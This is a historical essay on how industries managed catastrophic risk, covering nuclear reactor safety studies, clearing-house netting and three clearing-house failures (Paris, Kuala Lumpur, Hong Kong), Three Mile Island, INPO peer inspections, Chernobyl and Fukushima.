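In 1972 the Commission nevertheless recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major accident. Hanauer, who interviewed him, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" A team of more than 50 people produced a draft in 1974 (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400*). The team examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975.

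The Reactor Safety Study used event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The core would melt once in 100,000 years. If the containment fails in one melt out of ten, a large release would occur once in a million years.

To find how often each system fails, the team used diagrams called fault trees, working backwards from the failure to its possible causes as aircraft engineers did. As with an airliner's hydraulic systems, the result could be wrong if failures shared a cause. In the example, if emergency cooling usually fails because the plant has lost power, and the containment's cooling needs the same power, a large release might be nearly ten times as likely.

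The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years for 100 reactors and one every 20 years for 1,000. The team expected most melts to kill few people or none, because the worst consequences required a badly failed containment, unfavourable weather and a large population nearby. The study's summary compared nuclear power with dam failures, air crashes and other dangers, and concluded that its risk was very small.

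*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 1977) and other critiques challenged the results, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In its September 1978 report, the group considered the method a real advance and the best available way to compare accident sequences. But it found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because data on rare failures were scarce and failures with a shared cause were hard to count. The group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It also thought the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

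The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Small leaks, routine equipment failures and operators' mistakes contributed more to the chance of a core melt than the large pipe break that had dominated the hearings and the design of LOFT. General Electric had made a similar point in the 1960s, when it argued that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps. Lewis's group complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had changed their priorities to match the ranking.

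## Clearing houses from private clubs to three failures, 1853–1987

Unlike reactor regulators in the 1970s, who had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened, bankers and traders had many failures to learn from, because some of them went bankrupt in every financial panic. They wrote private clearing rules long before governments took an interest, and gradually tightened them. Three clearing houses still failed between 1974 and 1987, all in markets that had grown very quickly, while others survived the same price swings.

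### A basement on Wall Street

The number of banks in New York City rose from 24 to 57 in the four years before 1853. Each bank took in cheques drawn on the others, and porters carried them from bank to bank to exchange for gold. The banks settled the remaining balances on Fridays, in front of a Wall Street bank. SNAC's *New York Clearing House Association*, an archival catalogue entry, records that this system produced errors and abuse.

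Each pair of banks has its own account to settle, so the number of accounts rises faster than the number of banks. Twenty-four banks form 276 pairs, while 57 form 1,596. With a central office, each bank needs only one account. George Lyman, a bank bookkeeper, proposed such an office, and on 11 October 1853 the clerks of 52 banks exchanged $22.6 million of cheques in a Wall Street basement.

Members of the New York Clearing House had to accept weekly audits, minimum reserves and daily settlement. In the panic of 1857 they began issuing certificates that served as emergency money, for which all members were jointly liable. Two decades after the Clearing House opened, average daily clearing was close to $100 million. The banks therefore adopted their rules after the number of banks had doubled but before most of the growth in payments.

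### Netting between three brokers

A clearing house can reduce risk through netting, even if it guarantees nothing. It adds up what each member owes and is owed, and settles only the difference. *Counterparty Risk and the Establishment of the New York Stock Exchange Clearinghouse* (Bernstein, Hughson and Weidenmier, 2014) gives an example with three brokers. A sells 100 shares to B for $10,000, and later that day B sells them to C for $10,100.

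| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | C pays B $10,100; B pays A $10,000 | C pays in $10,100; A receives $10,000 and B receives $100 |
| Total that brokers must pay | $20,100 | $10,100 |
| Shares | A delivers to B, and B delivers to C | A delivers to C |
| Worst case if C fails | B loses $10,100; if B then fails too, A loses $10,000 | A loses $10,000; B loses $100 |

Without netting, B has to find $10,000 to pay A, although B has made a profit and owes nothing on balance. Brokers on the New York Stock Exchange had to pay by the next afternoon, and they borrowed the money from banks overnight. If interest rates jumped in a panic, or banks stopped lending, a broker in B's position could fail and bring down others. Netting removes B from the chain of payments, but A can still lose money if C fails to pay.

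### The stock exchange experiment of 1892

The New York Stock Exchange did not adopt netting until 17 May 1892, and then only for four stocks. Its bankers had pushed for the change. One bank president threatened that year to cut the brokers' credit, and McSherry and Wilson describe how the New York Clearing House pressed the exchange for a more efficient system.

The effect of a clearing house is hard to measure because exchanges tend to create one during a crisis, when prices are changing for other reasons. Bernstein and colleagues addressed this by comparing share prices on the New York Stock Exchange with those on the Consolidated Stock Exchange, a nearby rival that traded many of the same shares and had netted trades since 1886. A panic would affect a railway's share price on both exchanges, but only the New York Stock Exchange changed how it settled trades in 1892.

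Before the change, shares on the larger exchange sold for 0.09% less than the same shares on its rival. Afterwards they sold for 0.15% more, a relative gain of 24 cents on a $100 share. Sharp rises in overnight interest rates had also pushed prices on the larger exchange down relative to its rival, but Bernstein and colleagues detected no such effect after 1892. Because the exchange added stocks to the system gradually, the researchers could also check whether a stock became safer when brokers netted their trades in other stocks. They attribute at least half the reduction in risk to fewer chains of failure.

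*Net Settlement and Counterparty Risk* (McSherry, Wilson and McAndrews, 2017) found fewer broker failures after 1892 and no sign of weaker incentives to limit risk, although some economists had worried that central settlement would make brokers careless about whom they traded with. But when George Phillips, a member of the Chicago Board of Trade, went bankrupt in 1902, more than 42% of the grain exchange's other members lost money, even though it had a netting system.

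The New York Stock Exchange's clearing house began guaranteeing trades in April 1920. Bernstein and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the guarantee beyond what netting had already achieved. But they had less than two years of usable data, because they were comparing the exchange with the Consolidated Stock Exchange, which faced fraud accusations in February 1922.

### Who pays when a member fails

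The first clearing house to offer a full guarantee opened in the French port of Le Havre in December 1882, according to *Completing Markets with Contracts* (Vuillemey, 2018). Its members traded coffee futures, contracts to buy or sell coffee at a fixed price on a later date. A crisis in the coffee market in 1880–81 had made traders doubt one another's promises, and a group of established merchants set up a company to act as central counterparty. It collected margin but had no default fund, so its own capital had to cover any loss beyond the margin.

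Traders did not have to use the Le Havre coffee clearing house, but most did. Vuillemey compared coffee with goods that had no clearing house, and Le Havre with 22 other French ports, before and after 1882. Le Havre's share of French coffee imports rose by 11 percentage points more than its share of the other goods. Within ten years, nine more European exchanges had copied the idea. The clearing house was a safety measure introduced after a crisis, and it helped cause the growth that followed.

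Chicago's grain traders took much longer. Kroszner (2006) traces their rules in *Central counterparty clearing*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve. From 1873 a member whose solvency was in doubt had to open its accounts or risk expulsion. The exchange introduced margin at about the same time and a netting house in 1883, but the full guarantee came only in 1925. Members then had to buy shares in the clearing house, and could have to buy more if losses used up its capital. One explanation Kroszner mentions for the delay is that financially strong members did not want a guarantee that would make their weaker competitors equally safe to trade with.

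Kroszner argued that this arrangement worked because the members who would pay for a failure also set the rules, so they had a reason and the power to limit one another's risks. He said it was "hard to find fault with" the record of clearing houses for futures and similar contracts, and did not mention the three that had failed by then.

Sharing losses can also encourage risk-taking. The Paris stock exchange set up a mutual guarantee fund in the nineteenth century to stop one broker's failure from spreading. *Danger on the Exchange*, a study of that fund, describes how the exchange then had to look for ways to stop brokers from taking bigger risks at their colleagues' expense.

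### The paperwork crisis

By the 1960s American stockbrokers had netting and a guarantee, but they still delivered shares as paper certificates. After netting determined how many shares a broker owed, a messenger had to carry the certificates and clerks had to register the new owners.

Average daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 6 million shares in 1965 to 13 million in 1968, and brokers' back offices could not keep up. By December 1968 member firms had failed to deliver more than $4 billion of securities on time. A late delivery leaves the buyer's broker without shares it may already have promised to someone else, so delays spread from firm to firm much as defaults do.

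The exchange tried to slow trading. It closed early for part of August 1967 and again in early 1968, and it stayed closed on Wednesdays from June to December 1968. But investors traded more on the other days. On the day after the first Wednesday closure, they traded 21 million shares, a record at the time.

Share prices fell in 1969 and 1970, and trading commissions fell with them. Firms that had spent heavily to expand now had less income and could not be sure which securities they owned or owed. More than a hundred firms closed or merged.

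Congress and the industry adopted remedies after the damage was done. In December 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which insured each customer of a failed broker for up to $50,000. In 1973 the industry opened the Depository Trust Company, which kept certificates in a vault and recorded changes of ownership in its accounts, so the paper no longer had to move. In 1975, 83 years after the stock exchange began netting trades, Congress required securities clearing houses to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and directed the Commission to promote a national settlement system.

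The depository removed the bottleneck. On 19 October 1987 investors traded about 604 million shares on the exchange, 46 times the 1968 daily average.

### Herstatt and the 28-year wait

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Some banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks that day and did not receive the dollars they were owed in return.

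Suppose a bank had agreed to give Herstatt 2.5 million marks for $1 million. If Herstatt had failed the day before the exchange, the bank would have kept its marks and found another buyer, losing only as much as the exchange rate had moved. Because the bank paid first, it risked the whole $1 million. Margin of 10% would have covered most changes in the exchange rate but only a tenth of that loss.

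The solution is for a third party to hold both payments and release them only when both have arrived. The banking industry's version, CLS, opened in September 2002, 28 years after Herstatt failed. If one bank does not pay, CLS returns the other's money, but it does not guarantee that the exchange will go ahead.

The members of a single exchange could change their rules by a vote, but no one had that authority over currency trading. CLS had to hold accounts at the central banks of seven currencies and persuade them to keep their payment systems open during the same hours. The market kept growing, and by 2001 banks and other traders were exchanging about $1.2 trillion of currency a day. Over those 28 years no failure caused losses large enough to force a quicker solution.

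### Three clearing houses that failed

*CCP failures* (2018), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, counts only three failures of central counterparties in fifty years. The table draws on Cross's Reserve Bank of Australia article, *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties*.

| | Paris, 1974 | Kuala Lumpur, 1984 | Hong Kong, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Sugar futures | Palm oil futures | Stock index futures |
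| Growth in trading | 54,000 tons a month in 1971 to 1.9 million in 1974 | Over 150% from 1982 to 1983 | Over 1,800% in 16 months |
| Volume as a multiple of its earlier level | 35 | More than 2.5 | More than 19 |
| Price rise beforehand | Sixfold in a year | 275% in under seven months | 55% in nine months |
| Largest position | One broker with 56% of open contracts | One trader, using six brokers | One trader and associates with over 50% of purchases |
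| Initial margin | About 10% | Unclear | About 8% |
| Shared default fund | None | None | None |

BIS dates the Kuala Lumpur failure to 1983, but Cross gives a day-by-day account that places it in March 1984.

### Paris: a position nobody could sell

The Paris clearing house had the same name as the one in Le Havre, the Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises, and 92 years later still had no default fund. Bignon and Vuillemey (2017) reconstructed its collapse from French archives in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*.

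Most sellers of sugar futures were sugar producers and dealers. Many of the buyers were private individuals, whom the government had encouraged with a tax break. One broker, Nataf, held contracts for about 600 of them. Its share of all open contracts grew from 9% in January 1974 to 32% in October and 56% by the start of December. More than 90% of its clients had bought in October or November, close to the peak. Some did not know they might have to pay more if the price fell.

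The Paris clearing house could not sell a failed member's contracts before the margin ran out, even though the level of margin had looked reasonable. It had raised the margin from 140 francs a ton to 800 as the price of sugar rose, which kept the margin at about a tenth of the price. London's clearing house required only 2%.

On 8 November the exchange had limited daily price moves to 300 francs, about 4% of the price at the time. If buyers will pay only 80% of yesterday's price but the rules allow a fall of only 4%, nobody buys. Between 21 November and 2 December the price fell by 21% and hit the limit seven times. Nataf's clients ordered it to sell, but it could not find buyers. Some clients stopped paying because they thought they had already sold.

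Bignon and Vuillemey point out that without the limit, the price might have fallen faster and ruined the same people sooner. They put more blame on the size of Nataf's position. The clearing house had the power to demand extra margin from a particular broker but never used it. Other French exchanges had capped positions since the late nineteenth century.

Supervision was also weak. The Paris Chamber of Commerce oversaw the market, while the commerce ministry had a single representative on several of its committees. The minister had the power to close the market but was not an expert on its rules.

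### Why the clearing house waited

Nataf's account went into deficit on 25 November, but the clearing house did not declare it in default until 2 December. By then the deficit exceeded Nataf's entire initial margin, which left no money to cover the cost of selling its contracts.

Bignon and Vuillemey attribute the delay to the clearing house's thin capital. Suppose a clearing house has capital of 30 million francs, and selling a failed member's contracts today would cost it all 30 million. If it waits, the price is equally likely to recover, which erases the loss, or to drop, which doubles the loss to 60 million. The average loss is 30 million either way. But shareholders cannot lose more than the 30 million they put in, so waiting reduces their average loss to 15 million. The other 15 million falls on the members who are owed money. If the clearing house had capital of 60 million, its shareholders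 would bear the whole loss in either case and would gain nothing by waiting.

The figures for Paris were close to this. The clearing house's shares were worth 31.8 million francs. At the closing price on 2 December, Nataf's default would have cost it 8.1 million. One more day of prices moving by the daily limit would have wiped out the remaining 23.7 million.

A day or two of delay was defensible because the first deficit was only 2 million francs against initial margin of 74 million, late payments were common, and postal workers were on strike. Nataf also paid in another 21 million. But the clearing house kept registering Nataf's new trades, against its own rules. It could also have sold some of the contracts itself on 27 November, when the price did not hit the limit.

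On 3 December the minister closed the market at the urging of the clearing house and the brokers. Under the exchange's rules, if the market closed for exceptional circumstances, all contracts settled at the average price of the previous 20 trading days. That average was about 7,400 francs a ton, compared with 6,217 at the last close. Settling at 7,400 would have left Nataf solvent at the sellers' expense.

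The sellers objected and offered instead to take over Nataf's contracts at 6,217 francs. This would have cost the clearing house about a quarter of its value and let the market reopen. The clearing house refused and relied on winning in court.

Limited liability does not fully explain that refusal. Shareholders would certainly have lost a quarter of the company by accepting, but they risked losing all of it by refusing if the courts ruled against the closure. Refusing would leave them better off on average only if their chance of winning was better than about three in four. They may have been optimistic because a Paris court upheld the closure on 11 December. Brokers may also have influenced the decision, since those whose clients had bought sugar dominated the clearing house's governance, and its president's own firm held a small position of the same kind.

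Shareholders do not seem to have wanted lax rules earlier in the year. When the clearing house raised margins during the boom, its share price rose by an average of 2.3% over the following days. The incentive to gamble appeared only when failure was close, which is a reason to set the criteria for a member's default in advance instead of leaving the decision to managers at the time. Bignon and Vuillemey add in the later published version of their study, *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (2020), that managers also had a motive to misreport to the supervisor.

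France's highest administrative court overturned the closure in June 1975. Under a settlement that December, sellers received a price of 6,017 francs. Sugar had fallen to about 1,500 francs, and the sellers' contracts entitled them to far more. Sugar and beet producers contributed 15 million francs, and the large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each. The market reopened in January 1976, after being closed for 13 months.

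### Kuala Lumpur: a trader who had to buy

The Kuala Lumpur exchange opened in 1980 and had the world's only palm oil futures. In January 1984 the trader Loo Cheng Ghee began selling contracts, which committed him to deliver palm oil he did not have. On 22 February the clearing house asked his broker to restrict his trading, and he moved his business to five other brokers. As the March delivery date approached, he had to buy contracts to cancel the ones he had sold, and his buying pushed the price up further. All six brokers defaulted on 13 and 14 March.

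Cross says the sudden reversal of a price boom triggered all three failures. That fits Paris and Hong Kong, but Loo lost money because the price was rising. The price was down by more than half only when trading resumed, a week after the defaults.

The brokers had each deposited money against their own trades but had no common fund. Some people in the market had warned of manipulation early in the year. Board members reportedly held palm oil contracts and felt too conflicted to act. The commissioner's office had no power to step in and believed that the market regulated itself. A year later, trading had fallen by more than 95%.

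### Hong Kong: three organisations and one large buyer

Hong Kong's futures exchange began trading stock index futures in May 1986. A separate company, the International Commodities Clearing House, set the margins, and a third, the Futures Guarantee Corporation, guaranteed the trades. Robert Ng and a few associates came to account for more than half of all purchases, which they made through a small number of brokers. Many of the other buyers were small speculators whose brokers had lent them their margin, so it gave those brokers little protection.

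On Monday 19 October 1987 Hong Kong's index fell by 11%, more than the 8% margin. The exchange demanded additional margin that day and collected 96% of it. New York then fell by 22.6%, its worst day on record, and Hong Kong closed its markets for the rest of the week. Almost 30% of the next round of margin went unpaid, and the shortfall exceeded the guarantor's entire resources.

Cancelling the contracts would have spread the trouble, because most of the sellers were professionals who had bought shares and sold futures against them to profit from a price difference. Without the futures, they would have had to sell the shares into a falling market. The government, the guarantor's shareholders and exchange members instead agreed on a HK$2 billion rescue. BIS reports that the government injected HK$1 billion, which may be its share of the rescue. When trading resumed on 26 October, the futures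 fell by 44%, and 45 brokers missed their payments.

An official inquiry found that the two regulators had been passive. The government had ignored their requests for more resources because it favoured light regulation to attract financial business. The rescue worked, and Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls it the only known case in which authorities saved a failed central counterparty.

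### The ones that survived

Sugar prices collapsed in London and New York at the same time as in Paris, but neither the London nor the New York clearing house failed. Diversified financial firms did much of the trading in those two cities, so the fall in prices did not bankrupt them. London's clearing house, the International Commodities Clearing House (ICCH), could also borrow from a large parent company. ICCH set the margins in Hong Kong 13 years later, but an experienced operator was clearly not enough to protect a market with one dominant buyer and no default fund.

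No other clearing house failed in the crash of October 1987, although two American ones came under severe strain. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation both had difficulty collecting extra margin from their members. On 20 October the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system and encouraged banks to keep lending to securities firms, and the members paid the margin they owed.

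The American clearing houses also had public help, and some might have failed without it. But their members were mostly short of cash for a day or two, which lending could fix. In Hong Kong the losses exceeded the guarantor's resources, so someone had to cover the shortfall.

Rapid growth does not distinguish the clearing houses that failed from those that survived. Kuala Lumpur's market grew far less than Hong Kong's but still failed, because one trader's position was too large for the market. Growth did make such positions easier to build, by bringing in inexperienced customers and fee income that nobody wanted to turn away. None of the three places had a default fund, which fits Kroszner's argument. Members who would not have to pay for one another's failures had less reason to object when one of them took on half the market.

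## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and inspection by peers, 1979–2011

Under a 1975 law, American reactor owners shared some of one another's losses, as members of a clearing house with a default fund do. If one owner's accident used up the available insurance, the others could each be charged up to $5 million per reactor. Yet owners took little interest in one another's plants until the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the NRC's count, the United States then had 67 nuclear plants in commercial operation, and utilities had already ordered every other reactor that would open before 2023. Peer review, the inspection of one operator by experts from others, came too late to influence the design or location of those reactors.

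### A valve that stayed open

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Cooling water poured out through it for more than two hours, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident.

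The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, worked out why the operators did not notice that the valve was stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but it seemed to show that the valve had closed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level in the core. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. The stuck valve was at the top of that tank, so escaping water rose into the tank and kept the reading high while the core was drying out.

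The operators at Three Mile Island had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Atomic Energy Commission had earlier spent a year and a half on hearings about whether emergency cooling would work. It did work at Three Mile Island, and the commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve open.

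The control room made the mistake harder to correct. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The commission thought that at most a few tons of fuel had melted, but clean-up crews who reached the core years later found that about half of it had melted.

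Hot fuel tubes reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, but the building stayed intact. Roughly 22 million curies of radioactive iodine left the fuel, but only 13 to 17 curies, less than one part in a million, reached the environment.

Containment was only part of the reason for this. Most of the iodine stayed in water, and about 4 million curies of it ended up in tanks in an auxiliary building, outside the containment. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of other radioactive gases escaped, mostly through that building, but these gases disperse and do not build up in the body as iodine does. The molten fuel also stayed inside the steel reactor vessel, so the accident left open the 1966 question of whether a containment building could survive a core that melted through the vessel.

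### The warning from Ohio

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. Nobody was hurt. The reactor was at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

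Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. One Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority sent a similar analysis to the manufacturer, the NRC and the reactor safeguards committee. None of them warned the utilities.

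Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers. An airline flying an aircraft with a known dangerous fault would have expected an airworthiness directive. The NRC could send bulletins to plant owners, but it sent none about the valves until after the accident.

The NRC had also made little use of the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks. American plants had already run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the President's Commission pointed out that, based on the study's figures, an accident like this one was to be expected by then.

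### Twenty inspectors and a grade

The Kemeny commission told the industry in October 1979 to set and enforce its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every American company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that, as of about 2010, a team of around 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operating crews handle emergencies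 in a simulator and looked at habits as well as equipment.

INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

| Grade | Share of sites, about 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public congratulations at the annual industry dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No public mention |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | A 4 required the chief executive to explain it to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

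Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every site's grade. Executives with poor grades usually described what they were doing to improve them, and others offered to lend staff. INPO sent useful lessons to all plants without naming the site they came from.

Utilities wanted good INPO grades to save money as well as to avoid embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the utilities own, insures them against damage to their plants and the cost of lost power. It charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none ever tried.

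The NRC was the last resort when peer pressure failed. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including operators asleep on duty. More letters, inspections and meetings did not fix the problems, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The case gave INPO its reputation for power, but peer pressure had failed for two years before the regulator used its legal authority.

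INPO has since reduced its inspections of good performers. According to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), full reviews now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four people.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why utilities submitted to inspection by their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), he argued that one utility's accident would turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a stake in how the worst plant in the country was run. The $5 million each owner might owe under the 1975 law was a small part of that stake. Kemeny's commission estimated that the Three Mile Island accident would cost at least $1 billion, and every utility faced new federal requirements because of it.

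Utilities had the same stake in their shared reputation before 1979, but industry officials told Rees that each had behaved like an "independent barony". The shared interest was not enough until an accident made it obvious. A company can free-ride on such an interest, saving money on safety while benefiting from the others' good name, though insurance and the NRC made this harder. Most utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, so helping a neighbour did not mean helping a competitor. Advocates of an INPO for artificial intelligence rely on the same argument about shared reputation.

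Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and one thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet settled its rules for very small reactors.

### Fewer shutdowns, and several possible reasons

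Automatic shutdowns, or scrams, are a useful warning sign because each one strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail. The figures in this table come from *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own association.

| | 1980 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns per plant in 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | Almost none |
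| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 54% | 70% (76% in 1995) |
| Yearly radiation dose to workers at a boiling-water reactor (man-rem) | 859 | 184 |

The comparison makes the industry look slightly better than it should because it starts from 1980. Output had already fallen in 1979, mainly because of the accident and the restrictions that followed it. But the 1997 figure includes ten reactors that did not run at all that year.

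*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) made a more careful comparison, following 47 plants through 5,349 periods of continuous operation between 1976 and 1991. It adjusted for how recently each plant had refuelled and how long it had been shut before each run. The average run lasted 26 days before the reforms, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. After the adjustments, most of the fall in the risk of an unplanned shutdown came after 1985 and was concentrated in the plants that had been worst. Most of the others showed no significant improvement.

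That pattern fits a system designed to put pressure on the weakest performers. Bad plants also tend to look better later because some of their earlier trouble was bad luck, but luck probably explains only a small part of the pattern, since the first period includes about 42 runs per plant.

It is much harder to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. In the same years the NRC put permanent resident inspectors at all commercial plants and required changes to control rooms. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, in response to both INPO and the NRC. State regulators also became less willing to let utilities pass costs on to customers (Rust and Rothwell, *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, 1995), which gave owners another reason to keep their reactors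 running. INPO's own head of strategy told the American Nuclear Society, in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), that the utilities' staff deserved most of the credit.

In September 1989 INPO's president warned the NRC that putting too much weight on the number of shutdowns could lead to unsafe practices. An operator who knows that a shutdown will hurt the plant's score may hesitate to shut down the reactor when necessary.

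### The Navy's reactors

INPO had to create common standards for dozens of companies with different reactor designs. The US Navy had avoided that problem by putting a single office in charge of its reactors. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer who held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the office from the late 1940s until 1982. It approved reactor designs, supervised the manufacturers, trained the crews and checked how they operated. Trainees practised on working reactors on land before they went to sea, and Rickover interviewed the officers himself.

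The Navy's protections existed when the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed in 1955. By 1979 the Navy had more than a hundred reactors, more than the civilian industry had. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident that released harmful radioactivity, but much of the detail is secret, so outsiders cannot fully check this. Naval reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones, and their only customer did not need to make a profit.

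The Navy's controls on reactors did not protect the rest of the submarine. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board, and investigators blamed a faulty pipe joint that let in seawater. Within 54 days the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a separate certification system for hulls and flooding controls. According to the oil spill commission, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years from 1915 to 1963, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified one since.

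Under SUBSAFE, managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical office has approved. Rickover's office, by contrast, both promoted reactors and judged their safety, the same combination that had failed at the Atomic Energy Commission. Unlike the commission, Rickover's office remained responsible for its reactors throughout their working lives. The utilities borrowed from this naval tradition, and INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*.

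### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They were running the fourth reactor at very low power and had pulled out nearly all its control rods to keep it going.

The design made this extremely dangerous. In most Western reactors the cooling water also sustains the chain reaction, which dies down if the water boils away. At Chernobyl graphite sustained the reaction, and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, the particles that keep it going, so the reaction sped up when the water turned to steam. The design's second flaw was in the control rods. Each had a graphite section at its lower end, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rod went in, so pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the power for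 the first few seconds.

The operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor and the roof above it. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the area in 1986.

Soviet engineers had seen the problem with the rods during tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, and an accident near Leningrad in 1975 had shown how unstable this type of reactor could be. The designers did not fix the rods, and nobody properly explained the danger to Chernobyl's operators. The Davis-Besse warning had got lost among a company and several public bodies, but in the Soviet Union secrecy was normal policy. The Soviet safety regulator was also too new and weak to challenge the ministries that designed and ran the plants. Even after the explosion, the government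 said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

### "Safety culture" and a world association

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this, and its report introduced the term "safety culture". In 1991 the group defined it as the attitudes and characteristics of organisations and individuals that ensure safety gets the attention it deserves. A year later the group put much more of the blame for the accident on the reactor's design.

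The idea of safety culture was older than the term, since Kemeny's commission had told the American nuclear industry to change its attitudes in 1979. But the term's origin shows that criticising a plant's culture, which is easier than redesigning its control rods, can distract from the need to redesign them.

Concern for safety culture also did not guarantee that inspectors would find physical damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. INPO began special reviews of such leaks in 2003 and published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004.

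After Chernobyl, Rees's argument applied across borders, because an accident in Ukraine had damaged the industry everywhere. In May 1989 nuclear operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre. WANO adopted INPO's method of confidential reviews by visiting experts, but it had no single regulator or insurer to put pressure on a member that ignored the reviews.

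### What the reviewers did not ask at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, whose defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators and the electrical panels in the basements. Without power, the operators could not remove the decay heat, and three cores melted.

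The plant had several generators, but a single flood could stop nearly all of them. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres but had not raised the defences. The company was a member of WANO, but WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran and maintained a plant, and generally took its design and flood assumptions as given. A reviewer could check that staff tested the generators properly without asking whether they were in the right place. WANO afterwards added emergency planning and some aspects of design to its reviews, and made them more frequent.

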